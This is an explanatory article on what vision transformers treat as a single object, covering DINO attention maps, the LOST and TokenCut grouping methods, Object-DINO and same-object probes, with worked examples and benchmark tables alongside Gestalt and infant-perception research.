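# What neural vision models treat as a single object

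## What it means for a model to treat a region as one object

A neural vision model is a neural network that takes an image and computes lists of numbers from it, which other programs can use to name, find or describe what the image shows. In 2021 Mathilde Caron and colleagues observed that one such network had come to represent which parts of an image belonged together, although it had never received an outline of an object during training. Researchers have since tried to establish whether these groups follow individual objects, kinds of object, parts, or just neighbouring areas that look alike.

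What counts as one object depends on why someone is dividing up the picture. Suppose a photograph shows two deer on grass with trees behind them. A pale deer with antlers hides the middle of a darker deer without antlers, so only the darker one's head and hindquarters are visible, on opposite sides. Someone counting animals will find two objects. Someone sorting the picture into deer, grass and trees will find one deer region, and someone who studies antlers may want those outlined separately. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) used a similar photograph of overlapping deer. They trained a small classifier on a model's internal activity, and it could tell the deer apart and match disconnected regions of the same animal. A coffee mug is similarly ambiguous, since the handle is part of the mug, the logo is only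 printed on it, and the coffee moves with it when someone lifts it.

### Patches, embeddings and attention

Most of the models that researchers have studied for this purpose are vision transformers, which cut an image into a grid of small square patches. In Li and colleagues' experiments on DINOv2, a widely used family of vision transformers, each image measured 518 by 518 pixels and each patch 14 by 14. Each image therefore had 37 rows of 37 patches, or 1,369 patches, which form 936,396 pairs that could lie on the same object.

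The model represents each patch by a list of numbers, the patch embedding. At first, this list reflects only the patch's contents and its position in the grid. The network then revises all the embeddings in a series of layers, so a patch has a different embedding at each layer. Within a layer, patches exchange information through attention. Several attention heads work in parallel, and each head computes two further lists from every embedding, a query and a key. The head multiplies the query of one patch with the key of another, and the larger the product, the more the second patch contributes to the first patch's new embedding. A small network then processes each patch separately and passes the result to the next layer.

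Patches exchange information only through attention. Li and colleagues infer that a vision transformer cannot form a group inside a single patch. In their view, if the model registers that the dark head and the dark hindquarters belong to one deer, that information must lie in how their embeddings relate. Patch size also limits how closely the grouping can follow the deer's shape. An antler may be narrower than a patch, and a patch on the deer's outline covers some deer and some grass. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), a study of 25 models, left such mixed patches out of training and scoring.

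Four training methods recur in the experiments:

- Self-distillation, the method of the DINO models, trains a network to match a slowly changing copy of itself while the two process different views of the same image.
- Masked-image modelling, the method of MAE and BEiT, hides some patches and trains the network to fill them in.
- Image-text training, which CLIP made popular, trains a network to align each image with its own caption.
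- Supervised classification trains a network to produce the label that a person gave the image, such as "deer".

None of these methods gives the model outlines of objects. Li and colleagues suggest why grouping might arise anyway. Different views of one photograph usually contain the same objects, so self-distillation rewards features that persist across views. A caption such as "the red car" attaches one label to all the patches of the car, and a class label usually names the dominant object in the picture. They add that how each method leads to grouping still needs analysis. Comparisons between methods are also less clear-cut than the names suggest, because some models combine them. EVA-02, for instance, learns to predict CLIP's features for hidden patches.

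### Segmentation, grouping, figure-ground and binding

Computer vision and psychology have separate names for several things a system might do with the two deer. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel. Both animals get the label "deer", and because they overlap, they merge into one region. Instance segmentation gives each animal its own mask, so the darker deer's head and hindquarters share one mask, the pale deer has another, and the grass has none. *Panoptic Segmentation* (Kirillov, He and colleagues, 2018) combines the two tasks by giving every pixel a pair (*l*, *z*), where *l* is the class and *z* is the instance number. Pixels on the pale deer might carry (deer, 1) and those on the darker one (deer, 2). For "stuff", meaning shapeless material such as grass or sky, the instance number is irrelevant.

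Perceptual grouping does not require classes. Wagemans, Elder and colleagues (2012), in *A Century of Gestalt Psychology in Visual Perception*, describe it as the fact that observers perceive some elements of a scene as going together more strongly than others. The darker deer's two pieces may group because their colour is similar, or because the line of the back continues smoothly between them. If the deer walks, its parts group because they move together. The two deer may also group as a pair against the trees. Grouping comes in degrees and can happen at several levels at once, so a mask that either includes or excludes each pixel represents it poorly.

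Figure-ground organisation concerns the two sides of a boundary. Where the pale deer's back crosses the darker deer's flank, people see the contour as the edge of the pale deer. Peterson and Kimchi (2013) explain in *Perceptual Organization in Vision* that the border gives shape to the region on one side, the figure, but not to the region on the other, the ground. *Gestalt Perception*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, adds that the ground seems to continue behind the figure. The darker deer is therefore ground along its contour with the pale deer and figure along its contour with the trees.

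Experiments on models often use a coarser version of the idea, in which the whole picture has one foreground and one background. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* trained its classifiers this way on photographs with a single dominant object. On the deer photograph, such a classifier could score perfectly by marking both animals as foreground, even if it had no information about where one ends and the other begins.

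Feature binding means assigning attributes to the right objects. In a scene with a pale deer and a dark deer, a system might detect paleness, darkness and antlers and still assign the antlers to the wrong deer. The same failure occurs in patients with Balint's syndrome, which follows damage to the parietal cortex on both sides of the brain. They can perceive features but lose the binding between them. Li and colleagues call their subject "object binding", but they tested whether pairs of patches belong together and left more general forms of binding to later work. A model could pass their test on both deer and still misidentify which one has antlers.

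### Which things count as objects

Most experiments judge models against outlines that people drew on photographs, so an object is whatever an annotator outlined under the dataset's rules. Kirillov and colleagues note that the dataset's creator chooses which classes count as "things" and which as "stuff". Where several animals stand too close together to separate accurately, annotators commonly give the whole cluster one group label, so a herd may enter the data as a single region.

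Annotators also disagree. Kirillov and colleagues compared pairs of annotations of the same images: 30 from Cityscapes, 64 from ADE20k and 46 from Mapillary Vistas. They matched a segment in one annotation with a segment in the other if the area the two shared came to more than half of the area they jointly covered. That fraction is the intersection over union, or IoU. They then computed, for each class, a score called panoptic quality:

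PQ = (sum of IoU over matched pairs) ÷ (number of matched pairs + ½ × number of unmatched segments)

Full agreement between the two annotations gives a score of 100%. The averages were 69.7% for Cityscapes, 67.1% for ADE20k and 57.5% for Vistas, but the datasets differ in classes and scenes, so these figures can't be used to rank them. In one Vistas image, both annotators recognised a car, but one split it into two cars. ADE20k fell short of full agreement even though a single trained annotator produced both versions, six months apart. Part of the shortfall comes from people missing small things rather than from different ideas of what an object is. On Vistas, the score was 35.6% for the smallest quarter of objects and 69.4% for the largest quarter.

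Naming a class and counting its instances narrows the question. *SAM 3* (2025) presents a segmentation model that takes a short noun phrase and outlines every instance of it in an image or short video. An antler is an object if the prompt is "antler" and part of an object if the prompt is "deer". Even with a fixed phrase, some boundaries are ambiguous, since "mirror" may or may not include the frame. The developers therefore collected test annotations from three experts and allowed for more than one valid interpretation.

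For the Gestalt psychologists, who worked in Berlin from the 1910s, an object is a region or a set of elements that stands out as a whole, whether or not it has a name. The elements can stand out as a whole even if nothing holds them together. *Directional organization and shape formation* discusses an array of small squares that people see as one large square. If the squares were loose tiles on a table, pushing one would leave most of the others in place.

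In developmental psychology, Spelke (1990) argued in *Principles of Object Perception* that infants divide a scene into bodies, which are units that move as connected wholes, move separately from one another, tend to keep their size and shape, and tend to act on each other only on contact. Under her cohesion principle, two surface points lie on the same object only if a path of connected surface points links them, and under her boundedness principle, they lie on distinct objects only if no such path does. Two more principles apply when part of a surface is hidden. Under "rigidity", surfaces that move in different rigid ways count as separate bodies, and under "no action at a distance", surfaces that move rigidly together count as connected unless a gap is visible. Spelke (1994) later used a shorter set of principles, in which a moving object keeps its connectedness and boundaries, traces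 a single connected path, and moves together with another object only if the two touch.

The evidence came largely from how long infants look at things, since they tend to look longer at a display that differs more from what they have grown used to. Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod with a block hiding its middle until their looking time had fallen by half. The infants then saw a complete rod and a rod with a gap in it. If the two visible ends had moved together behind the block, the infants looked longer at the broken rod, which suggests that they had perceived one connected rod. If the rod had stood still, they looked at both displays equally. Colour and regularity of shape made no difference, though both affect adults. In related experiments, three-month-olds treated two stationary, touching objects as one unit even when they differed in colour, texture and shape.

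Spelke's principles set no boundary between a horse and a rider who move together, and Spelke thought that recognising familiar kinds of object would have to fill such gaps. The principles are also hard to apply to photographs, because nothing in a photograph moves. In *Discovering and using Spelke segments*, Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025) instead asked which pixels would move together if something pushed the object. They built their test set, SpelkeBench, largely from existing outlines. They removed sky and ground, then removed fixtures such as kitchen sinks and traffic signs by hand. They contrast the resulting segments with those from the earlier Segment Anything model (SAM), which often gives a separate mask to a logo on a bottle, a shadow or the lens of a camera. *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* (2026) uses the same benchmark and calls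 its targets "movable objects". What counts as movable depends heavily on the imagined push, since even a traffic sign, which SpelkeBench excludes, would move if a lorry hit it.

These notions mostly pick out the same regions in the photograph of the two deer. Each animal is something an annotator would outline, an instance of a named class, a plausible Gestalt figure and a body that moves as a unit, so a model's success on such a photograph cannot show which notion its groups follow. Careful selection of images can make this problem worse. In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) asked people whether two dots on a photograph lay on the same object. They first removed images in which the intended object was ambiguous, because they needed clear right answers to score the responses, but the notions are most likely to pick out different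 regions in ambiguous images.

### Four claims about a model

"The model treats this region as one object" can mean that a researcher can read the grouping from the model's activations. To test this, researchers compare embeddings directly or train a probe, a small classifier, on a frozen model's activations. Probe results need to be compared with a baseline. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* compared its probes with a guess from location alone, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, and with probes on untrained copies of the same networks. Probes on the trained networks did much better than either, so the networks had learned something about figure and ground. The result does not show whether the networks use that information.

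A stronger claim is that the models use the grouping in later computation, and testing it requires an intervention. Li and colleagues took the component of DINOv2's embeddings that their same-object probe relies on and shuffled it among the patches of an image at layer 18. The model's loss on its training task rose from 0.6182 to 0.6749, and segmentation also got worse. This is fair evidence that the layers above use something in that component. It is less certain that they use the grouping itself, because the shuffle would also scramble any other information there. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a clean split between "feature" and "binding" parts, and that they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

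The infant experiments contain a close parallel. Infants can detect symmetry and aligned edges, in some cases in the same displays that Spelke and her colleagues used, but they do not use either to join surfaces into objects. A probe trained on those infants' brains might well have detected the alignment, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that the infants used it to determine where an object ended.

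A third possible meaning is that the model's output shows the grouping. Researchers can test this by comparing the model's masks or answers with an answer key. The test works directly for a model like SAM 3, which produces masks. The DINO models produce embeddings, so someone has to train another component to turn these into masks, and a good mask may then be partly due to that component and the outlines it learned from. The score also depends on what the annotators counted as an object. A model that gives a bottle's logo its own mask will lose points on SpelkeBench but may gain them on a dataset whose annotators outlined logos.

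The strongest claim is that a model perceives an object, and no single experiment settles it. Some evidence comes from comparing models with people. Adeli and colleagues, for example, tested whether a model's patch embeddings could predict how long people take to decide that two dots lie on the same object. Other evidence comes from tests with artificial images that separate one visual cue from another. How much these results count depends on one's theory of object perception. To study this in infants, who cannot report what they see, Spelke relied on many experiments with different methods, some of which did not begin with vision. In one, four-month-olds held two rings under a cloth, one in each hand. The rings moved only together for some infants and independently for others. Infants who had felt the rings move together then looked longer at a picture of separated rings, and those who had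 felt them move independently looked longer at connected ones. Spelke took this as support for a single process that organises surfaces into objects for both touch and sight, but granted that two separate mechanisms could have produced the same results by coincidence.

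## Reading groups from similarity and attention between patches

Some methods need no probe or other further training. A researcher runs a photograph through a trained network and works out which patches belong together using only the numbers the network computed for each patch. The result can't come from outlines that a probe has learned, but it can still come from the procedure's own assumptions, and the best-known procedures assume a good deal about what an object looks like.

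### Attention maps in DINO

Interest in these methods began with DINO. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained vision transformers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without using its labels. Besides the patch embeddings, these networks have one extra embedding that gathers information from the whole image. It is usually called the class token, but "summary token" is a better name here because DINO attaches no class label to it. The summary token draws on the patches through attention, so each attention head yields a map of how much each patch contributes. In the last layer, the bright areas of these maps followed the outlines of objects. Different heads picked out different regions, including a small flag and some partly hidden bushes.

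Caron and colleagues also compared attention masks with human outlines from PASCAL VOC 2012, a dataset of everyday photographs. They made each mask from the patches that received the most attention from a head, keeping enough to cover 60% of its total attention. With the best head, a small DINO model reached an average overlap (IoU) of 45.9%. The same architecture reached 27.3% after training with labels, and a baseline that the paper calls "random" reached 22.0%.

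A patch is bright on such a map when its key matches the summary token's query. Each patch gets one number, which describes its relation to the summary token and not to any other patch. In the photograph of the two deer, both animals might be bright, but the map would not show whether they are one thing or two. Brightness is also relative, because the attention in each head always adds up to 100%. Keeping the patches that receive the top 60% of it therefore produces a region even in a picture of an empty meadow.

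The results also depend on which head is used. In *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels*, Siméoni, Puy and colleagues (2021) drew a box around the largest bright region for each of the six heads in the last layer. They scored the boxes by CorLoc, the percentage of images in which the box overlaps some annotated object's box with an IoU above 0.5. On VOC07, a set of about 5,000 photographs, the heads ranged from 21.6% to 45.8%. Picking the best head requires annotations, but they got 46.1% without any by choosing, for each image, the head whose box agreed most with the other five.

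### Similarity between patches

To learn how patches relate to one another, a researcher has to compare them directly. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For two lists of numbers *a* and *b*, it is

S(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| |*b*|)

where *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching entries and |*a*| is the length of *a* as an arrow in space. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. An affinity map takes one patch, say on the pale deer's shoulder, and shows its similarity to every other patch. Putting the maps for all patches into one table gives the Gram matrix, and some of the comparisons with human grouping use affinity maps or Gram matrices.

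Researchers can compare the embeddings or each head's queries, keys or values. A value is a third list that holds the content a patch passes on when another patch attends to it.

Two patches can be highly similar without belonging to the same object. Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023) argue in *Self-Attention in Vision Transformers Performs Perceptual Grouping, Not Attention* that attention in these networks mostly groups things that look alike. In their experiments with artificial displays, attention modules grouped figures by features such as colour. When one item differed from the rest, the modules generally gave more weight to the other items or to the background, whereas human attention tends to go to the odd item. If this carries over to photographs, two patches on the dark deer may be similar simply because both are dark.

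### LOST

LOST, the method that Siméoni and colleagues introduced, turns similarities into a box around one object. It rests on two assumptions. Patches within an object correlate positively with each other and negatively with the background, and an object covers less area than the background. A patch that resembles few others is therefore likely to lie on an object. The method uses the keys from DINO's last layer, joined across all heads, and has four steps:

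1. Link two patches if the product of their keys, *k*ₚ · *k*_q, is zero or more.
2. Choose the patch with the fewest links as the seed.
3. Take the 100 patches with the fewest links and keep those linked to the seed. These are the expanded seeds.
4. Add up each patch's products with all the seeds and keep the patch if the total is zero or more. Discard any region not connected to the first seed and draw the tightest box around the rest.

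Suppose a picture has only six patches in two rows of three, with grass on the left and in the middle and a deer on the right. Real keys have hundreds of entries, but these have two:

| Patch | Position | Key | Linked to | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | top left | (2, 0) | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 4 |
| 2 | top middle | (3, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 |
| 3 | top right | (−1, 2) | 2, 3, 6 | 3 |
| 4 | bottom left | (2, −1) | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 4 |
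| 5 | bottom middle | (3, 0) | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 4 |
| 6 | bottom right | (−2, 1) | 3, 6 | 2 |

Every patch is linked to itself. Patch 6 has the fewest links and becomes the seed. Because the picture is so small, the expansion step can consider the two patches with the fewest links instead of 100. These are patches 6 and 3. Their product is (−2 × −1) + (1 × 2) = 4, so patch 3 becomes a seed as well. Patch 2 has a product of 1 with patch 3 but −4 with patch 6, so its total of −3 excludes it. Patches 1, 4 and 5 are also excluded, with totals of −6, −9 and −9. Only patches 3 and 6 remain, and LOST draws its box around the right-hand column, where the deer is.

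Suppose the same six keys came from a close-up in which patches 1, 2, 4 and 5 lie on the deer's flank and patches 3 and 6 on grass. The calculation doesn't change, so LOST draws its box around the grass. Siméoni and colleagues acknowledge that when an object fills most of the picture, the seed may fall in the background.

On VOC07, LOST reached a CorLoc of 61.9%, about 16 points above the best single attention head. Replacing the keys with values lowered the score to 50.5%, and replacing them with queries lowered it to 30.8%. When Siméoni and colleagues skipped expansion and relied on similarity to the first seed patch alone, the score fell to 38.3%, and the boxes often covered only part of the object, probably the most distinctive part.

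The network compares queries with keys, never keys with keys. When Siméoni and colleagues built the graph from query-key products instead, the score dropped to about 31%, though this may be because a cut-off at zero suits keys better. Still, LOST's best groups come from a comparison that the network doesn't make, so they show that the grouping can be read from the keys, not that attention uses it. Li and colleagues checked separately, alongside their probes, whether attention follows the same-object signal.

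### TokenCut

LOST starts from a single patch and works outwards. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut*, use all the patches at once in a method called TokenCut. They give a pair of patches a link of strength 1 if the cosine similarity of their keys is at least 0.2, and otherwise a tiny strength, 0.00001. Then they look for the division into two sides, A and B, that has the smallest normalised cut:

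Ncut(A, B) = C(A, B) ÷ C(A, V) + C(A, B) ÷ C(B, V)

Here C is the total strength of the links between two sets, and V is the set of all patches. The two divisions penalise lopsided splits, which would otherwise score best because a very small set has few links to cut.

In the six-patch picture, the similarity between patches 2 and 3 is only 0.12, so the link between them has almost no strength. Splitting the deer patches {3, 6} from the four grass patches cuts eight links with a combined strength of 0.00008. The deer side has a total strength of about 4 and the grass side about 16, so the normalised cut is about 0.000025. Separating patch 6 alone would cut its full-strength link to patch 3 and give about 0.56, which is much worse.

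A real image has far too many possible splits to test them all. TokenCut therefore lets each patch take any number rather than a label, which turns the search into a standard problem in linear algebra:

(D − E)*y* = λD*y*

E is the table of link strengths, and D has each patch's total link strength on its diagonal. TokenCut uses the eigenvector *y* with the second-smallest λ, because the one with the smallest λ gives every patch the same value and so can't separate them. In the example, *y* is about 4 for patches 3 and 6 and −1 for the others, up to a common scale. TokenCut splits the patches at the average value and takes the side containing the largest absolute value as the foreground. If that side has several disconnected pieces, it keeps the one containing this value.

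The rule for choosing the foreground favours the side with fewer or weaker links. The values in *y*, each weighted by its patch's total strength, must add up to zero. In the example, two deer patches of strength 2 have to balance four grass patches of strength 4, so the deer patches get values four times as large. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that the foreground is less connected to the whole graph. A region can have few links because it is small, but a large region could also have few if its patches varied a lot.

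TokenCut raised CorLoc to 68.8% on VOC07 with a threshold of 0.2, and any threshold from 0 to 0.3 gave at least 67.4%. Its failures are more informative about grouping. Wang and colleagues report that it selects the largest salient object, misses one of several overlapping objects and can't handle occlusion. In the photograph of the two deer, it would be unable to return the darker animal's head and hindquarters as one object, because they aren't connected in the image.

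### Combining heads and layers

LOST and TokenCut read only the last layer and, in their standard form, only the keys. In *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026) argue that this misses much of what the network contains. They attribute the summary token's misleading map to DINO's training, which rewards a good description of the entire image. The summary token must therefore take in texture and context as well as objects, so its map has bright spots in the background and sometimes leaves objects out. To build that summary, patches first have to exchange information with similar patches, so Rawlekar and colleagues expected the grouping to be clearer in the interactions between patches than in the summary token's map.

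The Object-DINO method computes three tables of patch similarities for every head in every layer, one each from the queries, keys and values. To make each table, it scales the patches' vectors to length 1, takes the dot product of every pair, divides by a constant and applies a softmax, which turns each row into positive numbers that add up to 1. It averages the three tables into one per head, then uses a standard clustering algorithm to sort the heads into five clusters by how similar their tables are. It picks the cluster with the most heads from the last layer, calls all the heads in that cluster object-centric, and gives their combined similarities to TokenCut.

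On 4,000 photographs from COCO, another large dataset, the chosen cluster regularly included heads from intermediate layers, especially layers 8 to 10. Four of the twelve heads in the last layer were often left out. In the example that Rawlekar and colleagues display, two of the four miss parts of a man and the other two take in a lot of background. The following scores are CorLoc percentages:

| Method | Network | VOC07 | VOC12 | COCO20K |
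|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention map, best head | DINO | 45.8 | 46.2 | 42.1 |
| LOST | DINO | 61.9 | 64.0 | 50.7 |
| TokenCut | DINO | 68.8 | 72.1 | 58.8 |
| TokenCut | DINOv2 | 16.2 | 18.3 | 11.9 |
| TokenCut with Object-DINO | DINOv2 | 25.7 | 30.7 | 19.7 |
| TokenCut | DINOv3 | 26.0 | 30.3 | 19.8 |
| TokenCut with Object-DINO | DINOv3 | 30.8 | 36.0 | 23.4 |

The gains range from 3.6 to 12.4 points. Most of the improvement on DINOv3 came from the earlier layers. Selecting heads only within the last layer added 1.5 points on VOC07, while selecting across the network added 4.8. Combining queries, keys and values also worked better than using any one of them alone.

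Rawlekar and colleagues also used the maps to guide language models that describe images. They blended a model's ordinary word predictions with its predictions for a highlighted version of the picture. With LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions mentioning an absent object fell from 26.2% to 18.4%. A map that separates foreground from background is enough for this. They say their method can't yet divide the foreground into individual objects.

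The evidence that useful information lies outside the last layer is fairly good, because the accuracy scores come from annotated boxes, not from the clustering. Rawlekar and colleagues' finding that object-centric heads are most concentrated in the last layer is much weaker, since the method picks its cluster by counting last-layer heads. The low baselines are also a concern. TokenCut scores 68.8% with the original DINO but only 16.2% and 26.0% with its successors, and they don't explain the drop. Object-DINO improves on a procedure that was working badly, and even its best results are far below those from 2022. Also, in their test of different weights for the three tables, equal weights give 19.8% on VOC07, which matches neither of their main results on that dataset.

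Artefact tokens may be one cause of the low DINOv2 scores. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that some large vision transformers, including DINOv2, produce a small number of patch embeddings with much larger norms than the rest. These artefacts mostly occur on plain background and hold little information about their own patch but more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network was reusing uninformative patches as storage, so they added spare tokens, called registers, for it to use instead. Training with registers removed the artefacts and made the attention maps cleaner. LOST also worked considerably better on DINOv2 with registers.

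Artefacts could disrupt these methods. If an artefact makes a patch of sky look unlike the sky around it, the patch has few links, and LOST would treat it as part of an object. It is unclear whether this explains Rawlekar and colleagues' baseline results.

### How much of the object comes from the procedure

In all these methods, the network supplies the similarities, but the procedure decides which group is the object. LOST and TokenCut assume that the object is the smaller or more distinctive group, which is usually true in photographs. CorLoc is also a lenient metric, because it requires only one good box per image, however many objects the image contains. A high score therefore doesn't show that the network itself marks anything as an object.

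One reply is that the assumptions stay the same when the network changes, so if other networks score worse, the difference must come from what DINO learned. Some results support this. On VOC07, LOST scored only 16.9% with a transformer trained on labels, less than the 18.8% scored by Selective Search, an older method that proposes regions without a trained network. The procedure clearly can't find objects from just any set of features.

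But which features look better depends partly on the procedure that uses them. Siméoni and colleagues designed LOST around the properties of DINO's keys, and other features may need other rules. When they ran LOST on convolutional networks, an older design without attention, VGG16 trained on labels scored 42.0% on VOC07 and ResNet-50 trained with DINO's method scored 36.8%. They also tried a rival procedure, LOD, which scored 53.6% with VGG16's features and 43.2% with DINO's. They add that the transformer trained on labels may have done poorly because the two training recipes altered the images differently, rather than because it was trained on labels.

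DINO isn't the only model that groups patches well. TokenCut scored 66.2% with MoCo v3, a transformer trained to tell images apart, although Wang and colleagues raised the similarity threshold to 0.3 for that model. *Teaching Matters* (2022) compared attention maps with human outlines at every layer and found that MoCo, MAE and BEiT could match DINO. Maps from CLIP and from a network trained on labels were much worse than DINO's in the late layers but closer in the early and middle ones. This complicates the claim in the survey *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024) that segmentation doesn't appear explicitly in transformers trained on labels. *ViTAMINS* (2026) still calls it unclear whether only self-distillation produces attention that segments objects, but the comparison in *Teaching Matters* is decent evidence that other training methods do too.

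Caron and colleagues found similar evidence in video, where they carried object masks from one frame to the next by matching similar patches. DINO scored 69.9 on the benchmark's combined measure, and a network of the same size trained on labels scored 66.0, a much smaller gap than their attention maps would suggest. The label-trained network's summary token may ignore objects even though its patch embeddings still distinguish them.

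An untrained network would be the most useful control, but neither Siméoni and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report one. The label "random" on Caron and colleagues' baseline could mean an untrained network or a random mask. If it is a random mask, the comparison shows only that DINO's attention is better than chance. A comparison with an untrained network would show that the difference comes from learning.

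Work on DINO's training also gives a reason to doubt that its similarities separate individuals. Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026), in *Two Global Crops Suffice*, traced the quality of DINO's semantic representations mainly to matching two large views of the same image. Large views of the deer photograph would usually contain both animals, so matching them does not obviously train the network to tell the two apart.

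LOST can return a single deer when two stand apart, but only because it discards regions that aren't connected to the seed, which it would do even if the two animals' patches were identical. This step can't separate deer that overlap, and Siméoni and colleagues say they didn't design LOST to do so. The embeddings might still distinguish the two deer, since a difference in only a few of their many dimensions would hardly change the overall similarity.

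## Probes for whether two patches belong to the same object

A probe can detect a difference that doesn't show up in overall similarity, because it learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each of an embedding's dimensions. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether two patches of an image lie on the same object, a relation they call IsSameObject.

Li and colleagues took the correct answers from ADE20K, whose annotators outlined the objects in each photograph. They ran the photographs through a frozen model, whose weights stay fixed, and took the patch embeddings from one layer. In each pass through the data, they drew 64 random patches per image, which form 2,016 pairs. The probe gives each pair a number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the probe's weights to move that number towards 1 for same-object pairs and towards 0 for the others. They repeated this layer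 by layer.

### Four kinds of probe

A model could store which patches belong to the same object in several ways, and each probe tests for a different one. In the formulas, *x* and *y* are the two patches' embeddings, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and positive numbers to values above 0.5.

- The linear probe computes σ(*w* · *x* + *w* · *y* + *b*). It scores each patch separately with the same weights *w* and adds the two scores, which tests whether a weighted sum of features is enough.
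- The diagonal quadratic probe computes σ(Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ + *b*), where Σ adds up the terms for all entries. It multiplies the first entry of *x* by the first entry of *y*, the second by the second, and so on. This tests whether the signal sits in a few specialised dimensions.
- The full quadratic probe computes σ(*x*ᵀ*My* + *b*), where *M* is a square table of weights. It can multiply any entry of one embedding by any entry of the other, which tests whether the signal is spread over combinations of dimensions.
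- The class-based probe turns each embedding into a list of probabilities, one for each class in the dataset, and multiplies the two lists, *p* · *q*. This tests whether the model merely recognises kinds of thing.

The order of the two patches shouldn't matter, so Li and colleagues make *M* symmetric. They also split it into two smaller tables, *M* = *W*₁ᵀ*W*₂, where *W*₂ is the same as *W*₁ except that some rows have the opposite sign. *W*₁ reduces one patch's embedding to a shorter list of numbers, and *W*₂ does the same for the other patch. The probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Agreement between the patches on an entry counts in favour of "same object", except on the sign-flipped entries, where it counts against.

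The class-based probe can't tell the two deer apart. If every deer patch gets a probability of 0.9 for "deer" and 0.1 for "grass", then any two deer patches score 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, whether they lie on one animal or two. Li and colleagues therefore also trained a version that sorts an image's patches into numbered objects instead of classes. This version tests whether the model first assigns each patch to an object and then compares the assignments.

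### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a model's embeddings had only two entries. The first encodes which deer a patch lies on (1 for the pale deer, −1 for the dark one), and the second encodes which part of the animal it shows (2 for the head, −2 for the hindquarters). The last column of the table stores the same information in mixed form. Its first entry is the sum of the two numbers, and its second entry is the first number minus the second.

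| Patch | Separate entries | Mixed entries |
|---|---|---|
| Pale deer, head | (1, 2) | (3, −1) |
| Pale deer, hindquarters | (1, −2) | (−1, 3) |
| Dark deer, head | (−1, 2) | (1, −3) |
| Dark deer, hindquarters | (−1, −2) | (−3, 1) |

With separate entries, the dot product of the two heads is (1 × −1) + (2 × 2) = 3, while that of the pale head and the pale hindquarters is (1 × 1) + (2 × −2) = −3. A method that relied on raw similarity would therefore group the two heads together.

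The linear probe fails too, whatever its weights. Before σ, it gives the two pale patches a score of 2*w*₁ + *b*, the two dark patches −2*w*₁ + *b*, and the pale head and dark hindquarters *b*. For correct answers, the first two scores must be positive and the third negative. But the first two average *b*, so they can't both be positive when *b* is negative. The diagonal quadratic probe succeeds with a weight of 1 on the first entry, 0 on the second and *b* = 0, which gives every same-deer pair a score of 1 and every different-deer pair −1.

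The diagonal probe also fails when the entries are mixed. If its two weights sum to *s*, both same-deer pairs score −3*s* + *b*, and the pair of heads scores 3*s* + *b*. The two pairs that combine one deer's head with the other's hindquarters score −5*s* + *b* on average. The same-deer score lies between these other two scores, so it can't be positive when both of them are negative. The full quadratic probe solves the problem. It averages the two entries of each patch, which recovers 1 or −1, and then multiplies the two averages.

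On DINOv2-Large, Li and colleagues found that the full quadratic probe did better than all the others from the middle layers onward. Its lead over the diagonal probe is good evidence that the signal is spread over combinations of dimensions, as in the last column. They also conclude from the linear probe's weaker performance that IsSameObject "is a quadratic representation", in keeping with the way attention multiplies queries by keys. That conclusion is too strong, because the linear probe scores each patch separately and adds the scores, which is a poor way to compare two patches. In the example, it failed even though a single entry showed which deer each patch was on.

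The first version of Li and colleagues' paper includes a class-based probe trained directly on pairs of patches. It did better than the probe trained to name classes but worse than the quadratic probe, so the quadratic probe probably uses information besides class. The failure of the numbered-object probe is harder to interpret, because that probe has to sort patches into numbered objects with the same weights for every image, and there is no natural way to choose which deer is number one. It might do badly even if the model represented the deer separately.

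### Accuracy against the baseline

Most pairs of patches in an image lie on different objects. Always predicting "different" is correct for 72.6% of pairs on ADE20K, so Li and colleagues use this as the baseline. The probe on DINOv2-Large reached 90.2%, which cuts the errors per 1,000 pairs from 274 to 98, a reduction of about 64%. The last column of the following table gives this reduction for the other models.

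| Model | Best accuracy (%) | Points above baseline | Baseline errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7 | 14.1 | 51% |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5 | 14.9 | 54% |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2 | 17.6 | 64% |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8 | 16.2 | 59% |
| Supervised (ViT-L) | 84.2 | 11.6 | 42% |
| CLIP (ViT-L) | 82.9 | 10.3 | 38% |
| MAE (ViT-L) | 76.3 | 3.7 | 14% |

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kinds of errors the probe makes. If all 98 errors were same-object pairs classified as different objects, the probe would be missing more than a third of the same-object pairs. Large regions also dominate the figure. An object that fills half the image supplies about a quarter of the image's patch pairs, while one that fills a twentieth supplies about one in 400. A probe could therefore score very well on ADE20K and still group small objects poorly.

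Always answering "different" is an easy baseline to beat, and Li and colleagues report a stronger one in their appendix. It answers "same" whenever the distance between two patches falls below a learned threshold, and it reached 77.16% accuracy. They describe the distance as being between embeddings, but they also describe the baseline as a measure of dataset statistics, which would fit distance in the image better. Either way, the baseline beats the MAE probe. The DINOv2-Large probe makes 57% fewer errors than this baseline, compared with 64% fewer than always answering "different".

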